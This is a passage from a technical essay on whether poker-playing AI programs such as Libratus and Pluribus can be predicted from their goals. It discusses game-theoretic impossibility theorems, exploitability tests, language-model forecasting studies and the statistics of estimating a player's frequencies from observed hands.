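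The theorem applies to games in which neither player has an action that is at least as good as every other, whatever the opponent does. If the players are impatient enough, no beliefs let both of them learn to predict every conventional plan and also find a conventional plan that is best for them. In some games, including rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies, this is true however patient the players are. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. One player wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ.

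The proof uses the trivial variations. For any pure plan of the player who wants to match, some variation shows the opposite side every time, and by neutrality this variation is a conventional plan for the opponent. A player who could learn to predict that opponent would come to foresee losing every round and would switch, so the original plan can't have been the best one. A random plan can't be best either, because every pure plan it might follow would have to be equally good. The best plan therefore always lies outside the conventional set, where the opponent may be unable to predict it.

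Nachbar gives an example in which each player believes that the other always shows heads, always shows tails or tosses a fair coin. One best plan for the matching player is to copy the opponent's first move for ever. The other player can instead show the opposite of the matching player's first move for ever. If both start with heads, the matching player then keeps showing heads while the other shows tails. The matching player loses every round after the first but believes that the opponent is tossing a coin, because a head followed by a tail rules out the other two possibilities. In the published version, Nachbar (1997) states the general result more starkly, saying that each player chooses a plan that the opponent was certain they would not choose.

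Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every conventional plan. He shows that rational players can then reach equilibrium in a class of games that includes coordination games. Players in coordination games gain by matching each other, but in two-player poker one player's gain is the other's loss.

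### Foster and Young's theorem

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, place no restrictions on the players' initial beliefs or on how they learn, but hide the payoffs. They make four assumptions:

- The basic game is finite, two-player and zero-sum, and every equilibrium gives every action a probability above zero.
- Before play begins, chance changes each payoff by a small amount drawn independently from a continuous distribution. Both players know the distribution, but each sees only their own payoffs.
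- The players repeat this game for ever, see all of each other's actions, give less weight to later rounds, and always choose the best plan given their forecasts.
- They base their forecasts only on the actions they have seen.

If the changes to the payoffs are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of their forecasts for the next round shrinks to zero. Under the theorem, a player who never learns to predict can still forecast well in many rounds.

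The proof is easiest to follow in matching pennies with players who care only about the current round. Suppose one player is certain to show tails. An opponent who forecasts well knows this and is certain to pick the winning reply. The first player, forecasting just as well, would foresee that reply and choose heads instead. So if both players forecast well, at least one must be randomising.

But a rational player randomises only when both actions are worth exactly the same. In Foster and Young's example, the players compete for prizes such as an ice cream cone or a milk shake, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize. If one player thinks the other will show heads with probability 0.127, that player will randomise only if their tastes make the two actions equally good at exactly 0.127. After any number of rounds, only finitely many histories are possible, so a player could have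 reached only finitely many forecasts. The tastes come from a continuous range, so the chance that they make the actions equally good at exactly one of those forecasts is zero. So neither player randomises, and at least one player's forecast is badly wrong.

Foster and Young show that even if players think ahead and follow more complicated plans, good forecasts would force both to randomise for many rounds in a row. This again requires an exact balance that has zero probability.

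### Programs that don't adapt

Neither theorem implies that Pluribus is unpredictable. Foster and Young say that rationality and prediction do not conflict in ordinary matching pennies, where both players know the payoffs and the only equilibrium. Poker's rules also make the chip payoffs public. Kuhn poker also fails their first condition, because the first player never opens by betting with a queen in any equilibrium.

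More importantly, both theorems concern players who respond to what they expect from each other. Pluribus plays a fixed strategy and doesn't adapt to its opponents' habits, so a correct forecast doesn't change how it plays. An observer who assumes that its probabilities are fixed can estimate them from a long enough record. This is hard in practice because hold'em has so many situations that most will never come up twice. Libratus's overnight repairs made its strategy slightly less fixed, but it mostly didn't tailor its play to particular opponents. Professionals who adjust to one another from hand to hand are closer to the players in the theorems.

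Even for those players, the theorems limit only what they can predict about each other, and an outside observer may still see regular averages. In a simple learning rule called fictitious play, each player assumes that the opponent will keep to their past frequencies and picks the best reply. When two people play matching pennies this way, each shows heads half the time in the long run, although neither chooses at random. A forecast of one half would be right on average, but Nachbar notes that the moves typically contain patterns that true randomising would not produce. He also cites larger games in which the frequencies never settle and play cycles in a way that an outsider can easily see.

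The theorems do weaken the case for forecasting from goals in another way. If rational players can watch each other forever without reaching equilibrium, an observer needs a further reason to expect equilibrium frequencies. For Libratus, that reason is the proof that CFR approaches equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. But this is a fact about how the program works, and a goal-based model is supposed to predict moves without such facts.

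### Whether a goal rules anything out

A more general objection is that having a goal constrains behaviour too little to predict anything. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) responds to people who expect any very intelligent agent to act as if it were maximising a utility function, a score for how good each outcome is. They argue that if an agent doesn't act this way, there is another strategy that never does worse than the agent's own and sometimes does better.

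Shah answers that every possible way of behaving maximises some utility function, so we can't predict anything about what an agent will do from knowing only that it maximises one. For any plan, we can define a utility function that scores the agent 1 each time it does what the plan requires and 0 each time it does anything else. An agent that follows the plan then gets the highest possible score at every step. A robot that constantly twitches is therefore a perfect maximiser of some utility function, and so is a poker player who folds every hand.

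This trick is even less useful for mixed strategies, because even a utility function invented after the fact can't single out the frequencies. An observer could give a score of 1 to both betting and checking with a jack. Bluffing one time in three would then be a perfect plan, but so would bluffing at any other rate, because the average of two equal scores is the same in any proportion.

In poker, though, the rules fix what every hand is worth in chips, so the observer can't invent the utility function. A player who always folds, for example, loses 750 mbb/game. Shah himself expects an agent with an explicitly programmed utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because such a function has to be fairly simple. Libratus and Pluribus fit this description, since their regret totals are measured in chips.

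Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure objectively whether a system pursues a goal. Their criticism covers maximum entropy goal-directedness, the measure that failed on the jack in Kuhn poker. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a maze without cheese. Every path is equally good for finding cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. A first player who holds a jack against an equilibrium opponent is in a similar position, because betting and checking lose the same amount on average.

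Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice competing for one piece of cheese. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether this is a bluff or a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move then depends on how the other reasons, which a model with a single decision-maker can't represent. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that game theory can, but object that the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions and requires strong assumptions about what the players know. This objection is too strong for two-player poker, because the rules specify who knows what and CFR gets close to equilibrium without going through every complete plan.

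Rajcic and Søgaard's other main complaint is that goals are vague. Wanting to win a tennis match is different from wanting to win it by a certain margin, and an observer may be unable to tell which goal a player has. Poker players, too, may care about their rank or prize money as well as their chips. When Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each faced five copies of Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm offered an extra $2,000 to whichever of them did better. A player who knew he was behind might have gambled to catch up. The researchers didn't tell either man how the other was doing and used AIVAT to take much of the luck out of the scores, so neither had a reason to take more or fewer risks than usual. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful in suitable settings. Poker AI is about as suitable a setting as there can be, because the game has fixed payoffs and the program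 is built to maximise them.

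## Whether the programs' real play matches the theory

Anyone who uses equilibrium theory to predict how often a poker program takes each action assumes that the program plays close to an equilibrium. Libratus and Pluribus only approximate equilibrium play, and the size of their errors is still open to dispute. These errors matter to opponents as well as forecasters, because an opponent who learns a program's frequencies can profit only if those frequencies are wrong.

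### What knowing the frequencies is worth

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player loses nothing by publishing an exact equilibrium strategy. Programs that solve a simplified game and play the solution in the full one lack this protection. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, point out that simplifying the game loses detail, so the strategy is only approximately an equilibrium and a well-informed opponent may be able to hold the program below the value of the game.

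Suppose a first player in Kuhn poker follows the equilibrium with *a* at 1/3 but bluffs with half of all jacks instead of a third. Against a second player who keeps to the equilibrium, the extra bluffs don't change the first player's average loss, because betting and checking a jack both lose an average of one chip. A second player who knows about the extra bluffs will call with every queen, which doubles the first player's average loss from 1/18 to 1/9 of a chip per hand.

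Exploitability therefore measures the most an opponent could gain from knowing a program's exact frequencies, without seeing its cards or random draws. A forecaster can also use it to check those frequencies against equilibrium theory, which allows all of them if exploitability is zero but rules out at least some if it is large.

### Libratus's methods in small games

Full no-limit hold'em is too large for anyone to compute a best response, so Brown and Sandholm tested Libratus's methods on smaller versions of poker, with two or three betting rounds and at most three bet sizes. In their first experiment, both players could use only two bet sizes, and the program re-solved the rest of the hand only once, when it reached the last betting round. The table gives the exploitability of the resulting strategies in mbb/game.

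| Test game | Blueprint alone | With unsafe solving | With safe solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, two rounds | 91.3 | 5.51 | 22.6 |
| Large, two rounds | 41.3 | 397 | 9.84 |
| Three rounds | 346 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

Safe solving cut exploitability by more than a factor of four in every game. The unsafe method, which assumes the opponent has followed the blueprint, did best in the small two-round game but made the strategy nearly ten times more exploitable in the large one. Libratus uses the unsafe method once per hand, at the start of the third betting round, so this result is a reason for some caution about its play there.

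In the second experiment, the program's simplified game left out one of the three bet sizes, which the opponent could still use. When the program rounded the missing size to one in its simplified game, its exploitability was 1,465 mbb/game. Nested solving, which computes a new reply to the exact bet, reduced this to 148 with the unsafe method and 119 with the safe one.

That is a large improvement, but 119 mbb/game is still more than twice the 50 that a professional might aim to win. The figure also doesn't carry over to the full game, which has more rounds and far more possible bets. Brown and Sandholm's theorem does apply to the full game, but its limit on the damage from subgame solving depends on how accurately the blueprint estimates the value of each hand. Brown and Sandholm don't know the true values, so they can't use the theorem to calculate a number for Libratus.

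### Removing rare actions

CFR lowers the probability of bad actions gradually, so some still have a small probability if the computation stops early. Many programs therefore delete rare actions before they play. When Brown and Sandholm did this to Libratus's blueprint in the last two betting rounds, it went from losing to Baby Tartanian8 by 8 ± 15 mbb/game to beating it by 18 ± 21. If the two tests were independent, the improvement of 26 has a margin of error of about 26, so it is borderline whether chance could explain it.

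Brown and Sandholm say that removing rare actions tends to help against programs that don't adapt, but warn that it makes play more predictable and so more exploitable. The full version of Libratus didn't remove rare actions in the last two betting rounds, and in the first two it mostly used a different adjustment, which they describe as more robust. The frequencies of its actions in the first two rounds are therefore not exactly the ones that self-play produced, and an outsider couldn't work this out just from knowing that Libratus aims to win chips.

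*Strategy Purification and Thresholding* (Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh, 2012) studies two ways to make a strategy less random. Thresholding deletes every action below a chosen probability and rescales the rest to total 1. Purification keeps only the most likely action at each information set, so a program that would bet 51% of the time and check 49% always bets. A purified program randomises only to break exact ties.

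Ganzfried and colleagues' purified program, which gives up mixing, took first place in one of the two-player no-limit divisions of the 2010 computer poker competition. They think that exact probabilities often fit the quirks of the simplified game rather than the real one. They also point out that rare actions mainly protect a player from being exploited, and few of the competitors were trying to exploit their opponents. Of the 17 programs that came with a description that year, 15 played a fixed strategy.

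They found the same effect in 1.5 million random games, each with four actions per player. They solved each game with one action per player left out, purified the first player's solution, and tested it against an equilibrium strategy for the full game. Purifying raised the first player's result in 17% of the games, lowered it in 11% and made no difference in the rest. They also proved that purification can do better or worse than the unaltered strategy by any margin, depending on the game.

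Kuhn poker shows how purification can increase a player's losses. The first player with *a* at 1/3 bluffs with a third of all jacks and, after checking, calls with two-thirds of queens. The purified version never bluffs and always calls with queens. Against an opponent at equilibrium, it still loses only 1/18 of a chip per hand, because it uses only actions that were in the support. But it now opens with a bet only when it holds a king. An opponent who knows the purified strategy can fold every queen and never bluff, which triples the first player's loss to 1/6. The first player's moves are also fully predictable to anyone who can see its card.

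Even so, *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015), an essay prompted by a match between professionals and an earlier program, reports that some thresholding made a program for limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed, less exploitable. This is compatible with Brown and Sandholm's warning, because thresholding improves a strategy when it deletes errors left over from an unfinished computation but damages it when it deletes actions that belong in the equilibrium. A low probability isn't enough to identify an error, since equilibrium actions can also be rare. With *a* at 0.03, for example, a perfect player bluffs with only 3% of jacks.

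### Playing against known frequencies

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response (LBR), a method that takes little computation to test how much an opponent could win from a program by knowing how often it takes each action. LBR needs the probabilities that the program would use with every possible hand, but not its actual cards or random numbers.

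LBR starts each hand by treating all the program's possible hands as equally likely. It updates these probabilities after each of the program's actions, much as Pluribus does for its opponents, but it uses the program's real strategy and so gets the exact range. LBR then compares its own options on the assumption that nobody will bet again after its next action. A bet of size *b*, when there is no earlier bet to match, is worth

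*f* × pot + (1 − *f*) × [*w* × (pot + *b*) − (1 − *w*) × *b*],

where *f* is the probability that the program folds and *w* is LBR's chance of winning the showdown if it doesn't. Say the pot is 100 chips and LBR has a 40% chance of winning if both players check to the end, which makes checking worth 40. If a bet of 100 would make the program fold 60% of the time and leave LBR with a 30% chance against the hands that call, then betting is worth 60 + 0.4 × (60 − 70) = 56. LBR therefore bets.

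Because LBR follows the rules of poker, it can't win more on average than the best possible opponent. Its winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability, and the true figure may be much higher. Against a player who always calls, a perfect opponent would wait for the last card before betting and win about 50 big blinds per hand. LBR wins only 34 when it can bet from the start, because it bets all its chips as soon as it is the favourite.

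Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the annual computer poker competition over 100,000 hands in each setting. Two were versions of Hyperborean, from the University of Alberta. The other two, Slumbot and Act1, had come second and third in 2016. The table shows how much each program lost in mbb/game. In settings where LBR could bet only in the last two rounds, it checked or called in the earlier rounds.

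| What LBR could do | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only fold or call | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| Also bet the pot or all its chips, in the last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| Choose from 56 bet sizes, in the last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

At worst, each program lost more than four times what it would have lost by folding every hand. Even an opponent who never bet could win more than 400 mbb/game from any of them. Less than 24 mbb/game separated the top three in the competition. Slumbot also beat Act1 there, although Act1 did better against LBR. Results between programs that don't know each other's frequencies are evidently a very poor measure of how close either is to equilibrium.

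Most of the losses came from putting different hands in the same bucket. The programs' simplified games almost always included a bet of the pot and a bet of all the chips, so LBR could win thousands using only bets those games included. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that kept all hands separate but whose simplified game had only those two bet sizes. LBR lost 536 to it when limited to the same sizes but won 2,403 when it could use all 56.

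Libratus avoids both weaknesses late in a hand, because it keeps all hands separate there and solves again for the exact bet. This is a good reason to expect it to do far better against LBR than the 2016 programs, though it isn't a measurement. Libratus's win over Baby Tartanian8 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lisý and Bowling expected that program to be highly exploitable. They didn't get to test it, but its developers had purified the strategy to save disk space.

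### What the professionals could find

The four professionals who played Libratus are the only people known to have searched it for weaknesses at length. One possible weakness was the way it rounded unfamiliar bet sizes early in a hand. The overnight repairs depended on the professionals finding sizes that it rounded badly.

The bet sizes that Libratus repaired are only indirect evidence of real weaknesses, because it didn't choose them by how much they had won for the professionals. The professionals may have used a size often because it worked, because they were still testing it, or out of habit. The repairs also meant that a size could stop working the next morning, so the professionals never faced a completely fixed strategy for long.

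The team still lost by 147 mbb/game. Any weaknesses they found were too small, or too short-lived, to make up for their own errors. But they had to estimate Libratus's frequencies from the hands they played, whereas LBR receives a program's exact probabilities. Slumbot lost thousands of mbb/game to LBR but only 12 to the winner of the 2016 competition, so a program can lose little in a match and still be very exploitable.

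However, beating a flawed program doesn't always require knowing its exact probabilities. In *OpenHoldem*, which presents a set of tools for testing poker programs, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) report that a program that followed rules written by skilled players beat Slumbot, which was built to approximate equilibrium, by 57 mbb/game over 100,000 hands. This margin was far smaller than LBR's.

### Newer programs

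LBR has become less useful as programs have improved. Li and colleagues trained a neural network by having it play against its own earlier versions, and LBR lost to it by 336 mbb/game over 40,000 hands. They call this a sign of low exploitability but accept that it doesn't prove the program is flawless.

*Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) reports a more extreme result, in which LBR lost by 1,623 mbb/game, plus or minus 159, to a program that learned two-player no-limit hold'em in four days on a single graphics processor. The program doesn't group hands into buckets, limit itself to fixed bet sizes or search during play.

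A loss for LBR shows only that this method failed. Exploitability can't be negative, so a lower bound below zero rules out no possible value. Such a result can be misleading. With the limited bet sizes, LBR lost by 536 to Lisý and Bowling's program with separate hands, but a true best response using the same sizes would have won 90. LBR's large loss to the 2026 program still suggests that the program lacks the crude faults of the older ones.

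Even so, the new program did not clearly beat Slumbot in direct play, winning 13.5 mbb/game, plus or minus 36.7, over 900,000 hands. Slumbot's developer has improved it since 2016, so its old losses to LBR may no longer apply. If it still has similar weaknesses, two programs can tie even though one loses thousands of mbb/game more to an opponent that knows its strategy.

Another approach is to freeze a program and train a second one to beat it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) does this with Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which players bid on the digits hidden in everyone's hands. In three-player games, the learner played against two frozen copies of Solly. Its average winnings fell to about 0.25 units per round against later versions of Solly. This too is a lower bound, since a better learner might win more, but a positive figure shows that Solly still had weaknesses.

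Researchers can compute exactly how far a program's play is from equilibrium only in small games. *AlphaExploitem* includes a near-equilibrium opponent for a small version of poker. Even the best possible counter-strategy wins only about a thousandth of a big blind per hand (1 mbb/game) against it. No published measurement shows that a program for full no-limit hold'em comes close to this.

### What would settle the matter

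Brown and Sandholm have not released the full code of Libratus or Pluribus, and Li and colleagues noted in 2020 that almost none of the top no-limit programs were available to other researchers. Outsiders therefore can't run LBR on either program, although the test would be practical. Both programs compute probabilities for all their possible hands at once when they search, which is the information LBR needs. Lisý and Bowling estimate that testing such a program with *n* bet sizes takes about *n* + 1 times as much computation as normal play, or about 57 times as much with 56 sizes.

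The programs' randomness would not prevent the test. Libratus changes its bet sizes from hand to hand, and Pluribus can reach a slightly different strategy each time it searches. Lisý and Bowling dealt with a similar problem by querying a program for its strategy many times, averaging the results, and then drawing its actual move from a newly computed strategy. This measures what an opponent could win if it had a copy of the program but not its random seed.

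A heavy win for LBR would prove that an opponent could profit from knowing a program's frequencies, and so that the program was not playing close to equilibrium. LBR lost to the newer programs, which leaves open whether they play close to equilibrium. A stronger test would be to train an opponent against a frozen copy of Libratus until the opponent's winnings stopped rising. If well-funded researchers repeatedly failed to beat Libratus this way, that would be good evidence that it is close to equilibrium, though not proof, since a better opponent might still exist.

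Pluribus has no theoretical guarantee, but a similar test would still be informative. If six copies of it formed an equilibrium, an opponent who replaced one of them could win nothing on average across the six seats, even with perfect knowledge of the others' probabilities. If a trained opponent won consistently against five copies, that would show that Pluribus's play is not an equilibrium, and the opponent's winnings would be a lower bound on how much a single informed player could gain. The matches that two professionals each played against five copies did not test this, because neither professional had access to the program's probabilities.

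## How well outsiders have forecast equilibrium play

An outsider who can't see a poker program's strategy table can estimate how often it bets either by reasoning from the rules and the program's goal or by watching it play and counting its bets. Researchers have tried the first method mostly with language models, and in the main study they gave the models help that a goal-based forecast wouldn't have. The second method takes far more hands than anyone has published for Libratus or Pluribus.

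### Forecasting a solver's probabilities

Wang and colleagues asked language models to forecast how often a commercial poker solver, a program that computes near-equilibrium strategies, would take each action. Every question described a six-player hand in which two players remained after the flop, and included the shared cards, the betting so far and the acting player's two cards. The models gave probabilities for three actions: checking or calling, folding, and betting or raising.

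The researchers scored each forecast by averaging the gaps between the model's and the solver's probabilities for the three actions. In one example, the player held a ten and a nine of different suits, the shared cards were 8-6-5, and the opponent had just raised. The solver calls with this hand 63% of the time, raises 37% and never folds. GPT-5.5 forecast 12% calls, 88% folds and no raises. The gaps are 0.51 for calling, 0.88 for folding and 0.37 for raising, which average about 0.59. The forecast would have scored even worse under log loss, because it gave zero probability to raising, which the solver does 37% of the time.

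Wang and colleagues then gave the models rules distilled from the solver's play. They collected over 250 million of its decisions and trained a small decision tree to imitate them. At each branching point, the tree uses five numbers, such as the hand's chance of winning a showdown, to divide the probability among three branches. Each endpoint names a single action, so if 60% of the probability for a hand reaches endpoints marked "bet", the tree forecasts a 60% chance of a bet.

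The rules come from comparing hands. For each test hand, the method finds other hands in the same public situation that take a different route through the tree and that the solver plays differently. In the example, one of the hands compared with ten-nine was jack-four, which the solver always folds. A seven would give either hand a straight, but ten-nine would make the best possible straight and has better chances of improving in other ways. After seeing the comparisons, GPT-5.5 forecast 59% calls, 41% raises and no folds, and its distance from the solver fell to 0.025.

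The test used 100 hands and eight configurations, each a model paired with a reasoning setting. The last column of the table counts the usable answers when the model had the rules.

| Configuration | Distance, no help | Distance with rules | Usable answers with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Flash | 0.211 | 0.099 | 100 |
| Gemini-3.1 Pro, low | 0.235 | 0.106 | 100 |
| Gemini-3.1 Pro, high | 0.268 | 0.089 | 15 |
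| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 0.185 | 0.116 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 0.254 | 0.112 | 99 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.187 | 0.095 | 68 |
| GPT-5.5, low | 0.158 | 0.096 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 0.186 | 0.086 | 29 |
| Average | 0.211 | 0.100 | |

With three actions, an average distance of 0.211 means about 32% of the probability was on the wrong actions. The rules reduced this to 15%. The models also identified the solver's most likely action in 76.1% of cases, up from 57.2%.

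The two best results with rules came from the configurations with the fewest usable answers, 15 and 29. But the average distance also improved for the five configurations with at least 99 usable answers, falling from 0.209 to 0.106.

Much of the gain came from correcting forecasts of the most likely action. In 342 cases where a model had already identified that action without the rules, adding them reduced the distance only from 0.119 to 0.101. This comparison is slightly biased against the rules because it includes only cases where the unaided forecast had gone well. It still suggests that exact frequencies were harder to improve than the choice of the most likely action.

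### How much help the models had

This experiment doesn't test forecasting from the goal alone, because the rules came from the solver's own strategy and the prompts included numbers that only a solver could supply, such as the average value of the hand. When choosing comparison hands, the method also looked up the solver's strategy for the test hand and excluded any hand the solver plays in nearly the same way. This kept the models from copying an answer, but the answer still influenced which examples they saw. Wang and colleagues claim only that the rules help a model infer hidden mixed strategies, and they say the method can't yet work in live play, where no solver output is available.

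When the models received the solver's numbers without any rules, their average distance was 0.256, worse than with no help. When they saw the tree's route for the test hand, without comparison hands, the distance fell to 0.173.

The unaided forecasts come closest to a goal-based model, but they are still a doubtful test of one. The forecasting models had presumably been trained on a lot of writing about poker, which could help or hurt them. Wang and colleagues think it often hurts, because people who write about poker tend to look for the single best action. The study also has no naive forecast to compare with 0.211. When a player can check or bet, a constant forecast of "half and half" would be only 0.067 away from a solver that bets 60% of the time, but 0.333 away from one that always bets.

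A smaller experiment in the same paper may be more informative. It used a version of Liar's Dice in which two players each hide two three-sided dice. The game is unusual enough that the models had probably never seen it solved. GPT-5.5 on its low setting came within 0.112 of the equilibrium unaided, and the rules improved this only to 0.094. The average distance over all eight configurations fell from 0.174 to 0.105. These distances aren't comparable with the poker results, because the players have different actions to choose from. The experiment had just 31 test positions, and the researchers call it exploratory. The results are no more than a hint that a model can get part of the way to the equilibrium from the rules of a game.

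### Playing well without forecasting well

Poker results are weak evidence of how well a player forecasts an equilibrium opponent's moves, because a player who mixes the right actions in the wrong proportions loses no more to that opponent on average.

Provost and colleagues had language models play two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, their company's program. Each model played 5,000 hands, and the researchers used AIVAT to remove much of the luck from the results. GPT-5.3 on its highest reasoning setting did best, losing 160 mbb/game. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 204 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 308. GPT-4, the oldest model in the test, lost 1,362, about twice as much as a program that folded whenever it could.

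*PokerSkill* (2026) reports results for the newest models tested against this opponent. GPT-5.5 lost 132 mbb/game and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 170. With the paper's framework, which uses no solver and no further training, their losses fell to 57 and 87. Slumbot, the former competition champion, lost 194 to the same opponent, so by this one measure a general-purpose language model now plays at least as well as Slumbot did. But when GPT-5.5 forecast the solver's play unaided on its high setting, it put about 28% of the probability on the wrong actions.

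The benchmark can't detect wrong frequencies, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents. Provost and colleagues found many by looking at how the models played each starting hand. Facing a raise before the flop, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else. An opponent who noticed could fold to these raises unless they also had a very strong hand. The models seemed to choose the best action for one hand at a time, without considering what other hands they might hold. GPT-5.3 also misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, taking two cards of the same suit for different suits or the reverse.

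*PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested forecasts more directly by asking models for the correct action in 11,000 situations from six-player hold'em. GPT-4 named the right action 65.5% of the time, and both the right action and the right bet size 53.6% of the time. After training on solver answers, the much smaller Llama-3-8B scored 80.6% and 78.3% on the same measures.

PokerBench includes only situations where the solver takes one action more than half the time, and it counts that action as the correct answer. A model gets full marks for answering "bet" whether the solver bets 51% of the time or always, so the benchmark tests whether the model can identify the solver's most common action. The researchers also balanced the test so that each type of action was correct equally often, because a model could have scored nearly 90% on the original mix of situations by always folding.

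When three versions of Llama from different stages of training played each other, the version with the higher PokerBench score won every 50,000-hand match. However, the best version then lost to GPT-4 by 222 mbb/game over only 1,000 hands, despite having a much higher score. If the results varied as much from hand to hand as in Pluribus's matches, the standard error would be about 240 mbb/game, so GPT-4 may have won by luck.

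The game records suggest another reason. GPT-4 made donk bets in 15 of the 60 hands where it had the chance, and it won all 15. Llama folded too often. It had learned to forecast opponents from solver play, in which these bets are rare, and GPT-4 doesn't play like a solver.

GTO Wizard has a commercial interest in several of these results, because a wide gap between language models and solvers is good for a business that sells solver output. Its subscription products include the new solving tool that Pitt (2026) describes in *More Powerful Than Ever*. The benchmark's four authors all work for the company, and one of them, Philippe Beardsell, also co-wrote the August 2026 forecasting study. PokerBench takes its answers for the first betting round from the company's strategies. This commercial interest doesn't make the measurements wrong, but outsiders can't fully repeat the forecasting study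 because its authors aren't allowed to release the 250 million decisions, though they can release the Liar's Dice experiment.

### Counting from observed hands

An observer can avoid all this reasoning by watching how often a player bets. Suppose the true frequency is 1/3 and the observer wants an estimate that falls within five percentage points of it 95% of the time. The number of observations needed is

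*n* = 1.96² × (1/3 × 2/3) / 0.05² ≈ 340.

Halving the margin of error quadruples the number. An estimate within one percentage point takes about 8,500 observations.

These must all be observations of the same situation, and in hold'em most situations after the flop never come up twice.

Studying even the first decision of a hand requires a large sample. A player is dealt a pair of eights once in 221 hands on average, and in one particular seat at a six-player table only once in 1,326. Collecting 340 examples from that seat would take about 450,000 hands, and more if the observer counted only hands where everyone acting earlier had folded. Pluribus's 10,000 hands against five professionals should contain seven or eight examples.

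An observer can group situations to get larger samples. Pluribus sat in each seat about 1,667 times, which is enough to estimate its overall raising rate from that seat to within about two percentage points. But that rate doesn't show how often it raised with each hand. A player who raises with the best third of hands would have the same overall rate as one who raises with a random third, but the second would soon lose a lot of money.

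### Cards that stay hidden

Ordinary poker records also leave out many of the players' cards, because a player who bets wins without showing if everyone else folds. An observer who studies only the hands shown will get a distorted picture of how players bet.

In Kuhn poker, an observer who sees the cards only at showdown would overestimate how often the first player bluffs. With *a* at 1/3, one in four of the first player's opening bets is a bluff with J, and the rest are bets with K. When the first player bets J, the second player has Q or K and calls two times in three on average. When the first player bets K, the second player has J or Q and calls only one time in six. Bluffs therefore make up 4/7, or 57%, of the bets that reach a showdown, compared with 25% of all opening bets.

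Looking only at the jacks doesn't solve the problem, because the first player folds some of them after checking and the observer never sees those. Of the jacks the observer sees, 40% were bluffs, while the true rate is a third of all jacks. More hands won't help, because the estimate settles at 40%.

The observer could correct the count by giving more weight to hands that rarely reach a showdown. When the first player bets a king, it is shown one time in six, so each one seen would count as six. But this requires knowing how often the opponent calls with each card, which is the same kind of frequency the observer is trying to learn. Programs that model their opponents also have to work with incomplete records. The one in *AlphaExploitem* receives every action from earlier hands, but receives the opponent's cards only if the opponent revealed them.

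### The Pluribus record

Pluribus is unusually well suited to testing forecasts. Its hand histories are public, while those of Libratus are not, according to *Playing the Player* (2025). Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, used every player's private cards in their analysis, including those of players who folded. A record that includes these cards avoids the problem of seeing only the hands that reach showdown. Pluribus also normally follows a fixed blueprint in the first betting round, so counts from that round describe a strategy that did not change during the match.

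No published study seems to have used the hands Pluribus played to forecast its actions, either from its goal or from its earlier play. Researchers have used the hands for other purposes. *Rational AI* (2021) compares how Pluribus and the professionals responded to events that tend to make people play irrationally, and notes that some of the player names may be wrong. *Recording and Describing Poker Hands* (2023) proposes a standard file format for poker and cites a public tool for reading the Pluribus files.

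The outcome of a match can be hard to forecast. According to *Playing the Player*, Pluribus finished behind the professionals in actual chips and came out ahead only after AIVAT's correction for luck. This isn't very surprising in a match of only 10,000 hands.

A forecasting study could start with the first betting round. An outsider would compute a strategy from the rules of six-player poker, without using any of Pluribus's hands, and use log loss to score its probabilities against Pluribus's actions. A second forecaster could learn from half the hands and predict the other half. If the first did about as well as the second, that would be evidence that knowing Pluribus's goal is enough to predict how often it takes each action. The test would be rough because the record contains only the actions Pluribus sampled, not the probabilities it sampled them from.

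### Forecasts registered in advance

A new game would allow a cleaner test. The organisers would invent a small bluffing game that nobody has solved, train a program to play it, and keep the program's strategy table secret. Forecasters would receive only the rules and the program's goal. They would have to register a probability for every action at every information set before the organisers revealed the table. Forecasters then couldn't recall a published solution or adjust their forecasts after seeing the answer.

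Forecasters could use their own solvers and as much computing power as they liked. Running CFR on the published rules still counts as forecasting from the goal, because it requires no access to the program. It would be worth scoring these forecasters separately from people and language models that work by reasoning alone. If the forecasters with solvers did much better, that would mean the goal does predict the frequencies but the calculation is too hard to do unaided. Both groups should also have to beat a baseline forecast that gives each legal action the same probability.

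The organisers would need to train several programs separately for the same goal, because the game might have many equilibria, as Kuhn poker does. They could then measure how much the programs' strategies differ. If one program bets a certain hand 20% of the time and another bets it 60%, even the best single forecast will miss by an average of 20 percentage points across the two.

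## What carries over to other strategic AI agents

Pluribus's moves are hard to forecast because of its situation and its training, and other AI systems may differ from it in both. The limits seen in poker apply in full only when an agent meets four conditions:

- It faces an opponent who can notice its habits and adapt.
- It has information worth hiding, such as a card or the choice it is about to make.
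- It has a means of randomising.
- Its training, or the search it runs before each move, punishes predictable play.

When one of these is missing, an outsider can usually forecast more than frequencies, though not always from the goal alone.

### Taking the conditions away

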